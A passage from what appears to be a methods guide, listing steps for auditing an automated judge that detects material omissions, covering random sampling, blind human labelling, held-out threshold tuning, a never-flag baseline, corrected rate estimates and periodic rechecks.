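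2. **Draw a random sample from the texts under audit.** Sample separately from each product, publisher or type of text, because the judge may treat them differently. If about 10% have an omission, 400 texts will estimate that rate to within three points.
3. **Have two people label the sample with the source in front of them.** They should apply the written standard for material omissions one fact at a time, without seeing the judge's verdicts. A third person settles disagreements. Report how often the first two agreed on omissions specifically.
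4. **Choose the threshold on half of the sample and test it on the other half.** Report detection and false alarms with their margins of error. A sample of 400 will contain only about 40 omissions, so even the whole sample would leave a margin of about 15 points on the detection rate. Narrowing that to 10 points takes about 90 omissions. Planted ones can supplement the sample, but their results belong in a separate column.
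5. **Run a program that never flags anything through the same tests.** If it passes, the test can't show that the judge detects omissions. This matters most for tests of agreement with human raters, which should use a set where about half of the texts have an omission.
6. **Estimate the true rate with the tuned correction.** Publish the estimate from the human labels alone beside it. If the two intervals are nearly the same width, the judge is adding little and the money would be better spent on more labels.
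7. **Read where the judge and the people disagree.** Check whether a correct flag names the omission that the raters found, and whether the judge's misses have something in common, such as facts that appear in the wrong section.
8. **Repeat the check when anything changes.** A new model, prompt, product or kind of text can move both error rates. Between full checks, people should keep labelling a small random sample that includes texts the judge has passed.
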